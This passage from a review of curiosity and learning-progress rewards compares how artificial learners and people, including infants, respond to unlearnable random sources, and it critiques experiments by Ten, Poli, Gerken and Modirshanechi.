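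Some of the conflict over the sign disappears if the agent tests a stored earlier copy of the learner and the current one on the same new outcomes, instead of comparing results from different times. Earlier sections recommended this method for removing window noise. When noise becomes quieter, both copies predict the same average and make the same errors, so measured progress is zero. When the sorting rule changes, the old copy stays at an error rate of 0.5 while the current one improves, so signed progress is positive from the start and reaches 0.10 after a hundred attempts. The alternative expression of Lopes and colleagues is close to this comparison, but it tests the new model on outcomes it has already learned from.

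The test outcomes have to be recent. Mittal and Gupta's sealed audit, described earlier, uses a fixed set of cases, so after a rule change it would keep rewarding knowledge of the old rule. Chartouny, Khamassi and Girard go further in separating old and new data in *Multi-model reinforcement learning with online retrospective change-point detection*. Their agent looks for changes in each action and state separately, creates a new model when it detects a change, and then corrects its models based on when it estimates the change happened. This avoids averaging outcomes from before and after the change together.

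Forgetting still produces negative progress under this comparison, because the old copy predicts the forgotten material better than the current one does. The absolute value is useful here, and it is much less risky than before because two copies that have settled on the same prediction for a coin get identical scores.

The protection against noise weakens if the learner never settles, and in a changing world it should not settle completely. If it tracks a purely random number with a constant learning rate of 0.1, its estimate keeps wandering around the true average, so two copies of the learner saved at widely separated times differ by chance. The average absolute difference in their expected squared error is about 7% of the noise variance, however long the learner watches. If the learner mistakes the noise for a slowly moving value and uses a rate of 0.39, the difference rises to about 31%.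 The reward fades only if the learner recognises that the source is not changing and lowers its learning rate towards zero.

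## Whether people and infants lose interest in unlearnable noise

Designers can give an artificial agent a progress reward and watch what it does, but researchers have to infer what might be motivating people from their behavior. According to Ten and colleagues, Kaplan and Oudeyer applied the engineers' idea to people as the Learning Progress Hypothesis, which holds that the brain computes how fast competence is changing and adjusts motivation to match. If so, people who can choose freely should gradually abandon a random source once they have had time to notice that they are not improving.

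### Time spent on a random activity

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* with 382 adults recruited online. They paid each participant one dollar regardless of performance. On each trial a participant picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right.

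In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features, one of them irrelevant. In the third, the food depended on the combination of two features. In the last, the computer drew the food at random every time, so neither finding a rule nor memorizing the monsters could help predict it.

Everyone played 15 compulsory trials with each family and then chose which family to play on each of 250 more trials. The researchers told 186 people to pick whatever they wished. They asked the other 196 to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. The table gives the share of the 250 trials that each group spent on each family. An even split would be 25% per family.

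| Family | Free play | Told to learn all four |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Two features, one irrelevant | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Combination of two features | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People in free play spent about 59 trials on the random family, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They neither got stuck on it nor avoided it, and the only family they clearly favored was the easiest. People told to learn everything spent about 92 trials on the random family, more than on any other, even though it was the only one they could not learn.

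That second result is less foolish than it looks. Nobody had told these participants that one family had no rule, and they expected a test on it, so they couldn't know whether more practice would help. The instruction also helped them learn the other families. Of the 196 participants, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 in free play.

Hou and colleagues cite this experiment as a neuroscience finding and as the inspiration for Learning Progress Monitoring. They write that people tend to observe whatever teaches them the most, and that this strategy is naturally robust to noisy televisions. But Ten and colleagues recorded only choices and ratings, not brain measurements. The choices also support a weaker claim, because people in free play spent about as much time on the random family as they would have if they had picked families by chance.

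### Whether progress explains the choices

The evidence for progress in this experiment comes from a model of individual choices. It gives each family a value

value = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP

where PC is the share of correct guesses in the person's last 15 trials with that family. LP is the absolute difference between the share correct in the first ten of those trials and the share correct in the last nine. The higher a family's value, the more likely the model is to choose it. Ten and colleagues fitted the two weights separately for each person.

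They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The model with both terms averaged 492, against 693 for random choice. It was the best model for 71% of the people told to learn everything and 74% of those in free play. On average it beat each person's next-best model by about 21 points. The researchers conclude that people are sensitive to both their progress and their success rate.

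A better fit shows that the progress term helps to predict choices, but it doesn't show that people seek progress, because the weight can be negative. After scaling, the progress weight averaged 0.08 in free play and 0.06 among people told to learn everything, only 1.6 and 1.3 standard errors above zero. The standard deviation was about 0.64 in both groups, so a large minority of people must have had negative weights and preferred families where their results had been steady. Success rate had a much clearer effect, with an average weight of 0.26 in free play and −0.23 among those told to learn everything. The first group therefore leaned towards families where they did well, and the second towards families where they failed.

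This measure shares the weakness of absolute progress described earlier. A person guessing at random would produce an average LP of about 0.14, while someone whose success rate climbed steadily from 50% to 100% over 50 trials would have a true gain of only about 0.055 between the two parts of the window. A person who followed this measure would therefore have had little reason to leave the random family.

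Some results do favor the progress account. People with higher progress weights tended to prefer the hardest learnable family, but not the random one. Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of people drawn mainly to low success rates. In free play, the progress group preferred the hardest learnable family to the random one, while the other group preferred the random one.

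But Ten and colleagues defined these groups using weights fitted to the same choices. A person drawn to low success rates will, by definition, end up choosing the random family, where success stays lowest. The comparison shows that seeking out failure is a poor way to learn, but it is weaker evidence that attention to progress protects people from noise.

#### Staying or leaving

Another test is whether people leave an activity when progress stops. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 young adults play an online game with three characters that hid behind a long hedge. Players picked a character, clicked where they thought it would reappear, and then saw where it did. They could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for good guesses. The game ended once any character had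 hidden 35 times, after 74 trials on average.

Each character hid in places scattered around an average position. One character had a wide scatter and an average that rarely moved, another had a narrow scatter and an average that moved often, and the third was in between. The researchers fitted a learning model to the players' guesses and used it to estimate progress as the previous prediction error minus the current one.

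Players stayed longer with a character while progress was high. An increase of one standard deviation in progress reduced the odds of switching on the next trial by about 12%. When players did switch, they tended to choose characters with greater expected progress, but novelty had a larger effect. An increase of one standard deviation in expected progress multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.27. The same increase in novelty, meaning less time already spent with the character, multiplied the odds by 2.39. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

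Because this progress measure covers only two guesses, much of it is luck. With the noisiest character, a player who already knows the average position still has a smaller error than last time on about half of the trials. Expected progress has a similar weakness, because it is the latest error minus the error the model expects next, so it is highest just after an unusually bad guess. The results therefore fit a simpler description: people are a little more likely to leave after a guess that was worse than the one before, and to return to a character they left after a bad miss.

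Players improved with the characters that had narrow or moderate scatter, but not with the noisiest one, and they named that one as their least favorite most often. Their estimated learning rate for it also rose during the game. A rising rate is the wrong response to stable noise, though Poli and colleagues see it as flexible adaptation. The players may have mistaken noise for movement, as many people did in the bird game described earlier. This experiment had no fully random option, since even the noisiest character had an average position to learn.

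In a later experiment, reported in *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Koolen and colleagues (2024) let 70 students choose among four cartoon animals in each of three settings. One animal in each setting followed a pattern they call unlearnable, with heavy noise and an average position that never moved. As in the hedge game, players' errors did not fall with this animal. The best of four models of when people left an animal included progress, novelty and expected error.

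Students' use of progress varied with how their parents rated them on insistence on sameness, a trait linked to autism. Those rated low relied on progress early in their time with an animal and on expected error later, while those rated high were more persistent at first and relied on progress later. Both groups preferred novel animals when they switched.

The researchers discarded each student's data from any setting after the one in which the student reported getting bored. This makes sense for a study of how people explore while still curious, but it removes behavior that could show how interest fades. Only 42 students had a parent's rating, so the differences between groups come from a small sample.

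Poli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb that found no effect of progress. Adults chose freely among 64 games of varying difficulty and reported how much they felt they had improved, but their reports did not predict which games they chose next. They moved from easier to harder games and preferred new ones to familiar ones. Self-reports may be a poor measure of progress, but the preference for novelty appears in all three experiments.

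### Infants listening to Russian

Infants can't say what interests them, so researchers measure how long they pay attention. In *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain'*, Gerken, Balcomb and Minton (2011) played lists of Russian words to 17-month-olds who had heard mostly English. Feminine words appeared with the endings "oj" and "u", and masculine words with "ya" and "yem". An infant who discovers the two classes can hear a word with one ending and predict its other ending.

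In the learnable list, some feminine stems ended in "k" and some masculine ones in "tel", which gave an extra clue to the classes. Earlier experiments had shown that infants of this age can learn the classes with the clue, but that neither infants nor adults can learn them without it. The second list left out the clue. It still had a pattern, so it was not random, but these learners could not learn the pattern.

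Each infant heard one list while looking at a checkerboard on a screen. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The session ended when total looking time over four trials fell below half the total for the first four.

The infants might have just liked the repeated "k" and "tel" sounds. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore swapped the endings of the two classes to make a new list with the same structure. They compared it with a mixture of the original and swapped lists, which kept the sounds but removed the rule, because every word could take any of the four endings. Fifteen infants heard each list.

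| List | Trials before losing interest | Total listening time |
|---|---|---|
| Russian with the clue | 22.9 | 150 seconds |
| Russian without the clue | 14.9 | 84 seconds |
| Swapped endings, with the clue | 20.5 | 115 seconds |
| Mixture with no rule | 13.6 | 64 seconds |

In both experiments, infants listened to the learnable list nearly twice as long as to the unlearnable one, whether the unlearnable list had a pattern too hard for them or no rule at all. This result is closer to the progress account's prediction than any result in the adult studies.

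The samples were small, however, and the differences in the number of trials were barely significant. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 23 more infants who cried or became fussy before losing interest, 13 of whom were hearing the mixture. The mixture also contained twice as many words as any other list.

Infant findings from small samples have failed to replicate before. *ManyBabies 3* tested 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories for a different kind of rule learning, which a famous earlier study had reported, and found strong evidence that the effect was absent. That doesn't contradict Gerken and colleagues, whose infants were older and did a different task, but it is a reason to repeat their study with a larger sample.

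It is also unclear what held the infants' attention. In an earlier experiment, infants did not show that they had learned the classes until they had heard about 150 seconds of the learnable list. Infants who heard the unlearnable lists lost interest after 84 and 64 seconds, well before those hearing the learnable list could have found the rule. If progress guided the infants, they must have sensed it before they could predict the endings, much as the potion players seemed to value the recipes they had ruled out.

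Gerken and colleagues suggest that infants stay interested because they keep finding small local patterns. In support, they report that during the first eight trials of a learnable list, listening time rose from one trial to the next on an average of 3.5 occasions, compared with 3.0 for the others, a small but statistically significant difference. They also suggest that infants may track something very like Schmidhuber's compression progress.

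Infants might also prefer material of a certain complexity without tracking their progress. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, found that infants attend most to visual sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex. A list with a pattern infants can find could fall in that middle range, while a patternless mixture could be too complex. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to hold complexity constant while varying how much the infants improve.

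### A random area that people kept exploring

The strongest evidence against the progress account in adults comes from Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. They built an environment of 61 images, in which clicking one of three discs below an image led to another image. Three images were goals, six formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that led back to the start of the path.

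The other 50 images made up a random area. At the fourth image on the path, one disc led to a randomly chosen image in this area. Inside the area, two discs led to another random image, and the third, always in the same place, led back to the path, so a participant could leave with one click. The area contained no reward.

Participants had to reach a goal five times, and each search was one episode. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had seen pictures of them. They did not know that the path led to the same goal practically every time. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The value of the goal they kept reaching was random. After the first episode, 21 of the 57 participants had found the 2-franc goal and had good reason to keep looking. Another 19 had found the 3-franc goal, and 17 had found the 4-franc goal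 and could earn nothing more by exploring.

During the first episode, people learned to avoid the traps and spent a growing share of their time in the random area. In the next four, those who had found less valuable goals searched longer and spent a larger share of their time among the random images. The 2-franc group did not shorten their searches as the episodes went on. The correlation between episode number and search length was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.37. The researchers calculate that the data were 3.7 times as likely if the true correlation was zero than if it was not, which is moderate evidence for no correlation. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random area.

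The participants had learned much of the route to the goal, so they were not simply lost. At the end, the researchers gave them pictures of the states and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% drew each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. About 28% linked the fourth image to the one random image in the set. Half of those people had never made that move, so they seem to have understood that the disc could lead there.

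#### What each reward would do

In the *Supplementary materials* to the same paper, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues simulated agents with perfect memory, each driven by a single internal reward. Agents that sought information gain first reached the goal in a median of 57 actions, compared with 68 for novelty, 74 for surprise and 236 for agents that clicked at random.

The information-gain agents lost interest in the random area in later episodes, while the surprise-seeking agents often got stuck there, as in the simulated rooms described earlier. By the fifth episode, more than half of the surprise-seeking agents failed to get out within 3,000 actions. The novelty-seeking agents also spent more time in the random area in later episodes. The information-gain agents' searches became shorter, and the correlation between search length and episode number was about −0.4 or lower, outside the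 range found in people.

The novelty reward in these models is −log p, where p is the image's share of everything seen so far. If someone spends half of their time in the random area, each of its 50 images makes up about 1% of what they see, and each of the eight non-goal images outside it makes up about 6%. The reward is then 4.6 nats for a random image and 2.8 for one of the others. More exploration doesn't change this difference if the shares stay the same. The difference disappears only when all 58 images are equally common, which requires spending 86% of the time in the random area.

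The researchers then fitted four models to the participants' choices. Three had an internal reward, for novelty, information gain or surprise, and the fourth had none. Every model also allowed for money-seeking, and the balance between money and exploration could vary with the value of the goal found. The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model fitted best for most people in each of the three groups, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of choices in the first episode and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% by chance.

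The fitted models also allowed for forgetting. A forgetful learner always has something to relearn, so the information-gain model could have predicted that people would stay in the random area longer than the simulated agents with perfect memory did. Novelty still explained people's behavior better than information gain.

#### The researchers' caveats

Modirshanechi and colleagues say their random area differs from a grey, flickering screen because people did not watch it passively. Each click brought a new picture, as when someone changes channels. The researchers compare this to scrolling through videos on social media. They accept that the 2-franc group had a sensible reason to keep searching, but claim that these people explored the random area more than was useful.

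The novelty model has 27 free parameters, and the researchers regard it as a way to summarize thousands of choices, not a confirmed description of what happens in the mind. They studied only the search for a rewarding goal, and say that exploration without rewards may work differently. Participants lost nothing by taking more time or clicking more, which may have encouraged them to explore more.

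They also excluded two people who had not finished and four whom they judged inattentive for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions in the last four episodes. But someone strongly attracted to the random area would also take many actions, and three of these four people were in the 4-franc group, so the results may understate how persistent people were.

### Why these findings could both hold

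People in the monster game guessed on every trial and learned whether they were right, so they built up a success rate for each family. In the random area, people made no predictions and got no feedback, so a signal based on performance would have no data unless they silently guessed which image would come next.

The monster game also presents its activities already divided and labelled. The four families are always on the screen, and everyone has tried each one 15 times before choosing. In the other experiment, people had to discover for themselves that 50 scattered images belonged together. The environment contains 101 clicks with random results, one from the path and two from each image in the random area. Someone who groups these clicks needs to learn only that they lead anywhere in the area, but someone who treats each one separately has 101 sources to learn, each with about 50 possible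 outcomes, and could still be making progress after hundreds of clicks. On this reading, people lingered because they were still learning about the noise, which is consistent with the progress account.

Monsters in the random family varied in only two features, so there was soon nothing new to see. In the random area, about 18 of the 50 images would still be unseen after 50 random moves, and about seven after 100. A person might keep clicking to see new pictures without liking randomness itself. This would also fit the hedge game, where novelty influenced people's choice of character more than expected progress did. Static on a real television has almost no novelty of this kind, because one screen of it looks much like the next to a person.

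Goals also change how long people stay with noise. In the monster game, asking people to learn everything raised the random family's share from 23% to 37%, although the activities were identical. In the other experiment, people who could hope for a better reward spent more time in the random area than those who could not. Someone looking for something has to search places they don't yet understand, and it can take a long time to recognize that a place is random. Goals don't fully explain the behavior, since some of the 4-franc group explored the random area with nothing to gain.

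These experiments suggest that adults avoid noise only weakly, if at all. They seem to avoid it best when they have a clear record of their results, can choose their activities freely, and see pictures that soon become familiar.

#### The comparisons that are missing

Modirshanechi and colleagues did not fit ordinary learning progress separately. They group progress measures with information gain, because both should vanish as experience accumulates, and expect their conclusion to hold for the whole group. That expectation is reasonable for signed progress, but not for the absolute progress that Ten and colleagues fitted, which never vanishes on noise. A model that uses absolute progress might predict that people would stay in the random area, so the poor fit of information gain doesn't rule it out. To test it, researchers would need to ask participants to predict the next image, because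 the original task produced no record of successes and failures.

For the monster game, by contrast, Ten and colleagues did add a measure of how familiar each family was, and the weights on progress and success rate remained important. But they did not test information gain, which could separate people who respond to learning from people who respond to lucky streaks.

None of these experiments varied both the kind of noise and whether people had a goal. A researcher could build a random area with either 50 different pictures or a few that keep repeating, and send some people in to look for money and others simply to explore. If novelty drives people, they should leave the repeating pictures early but keep returning to the varied ones, with or without a goal. If they follow progress, they should lose interest in both kinds once they work out that the pictures come at random, though a goal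 might delay this. The infant studies need a simpler change, which is to let infants choose between words with a rule and words without one. Each infant heard only one list and could only look away, so we don't yet know which they would choose.
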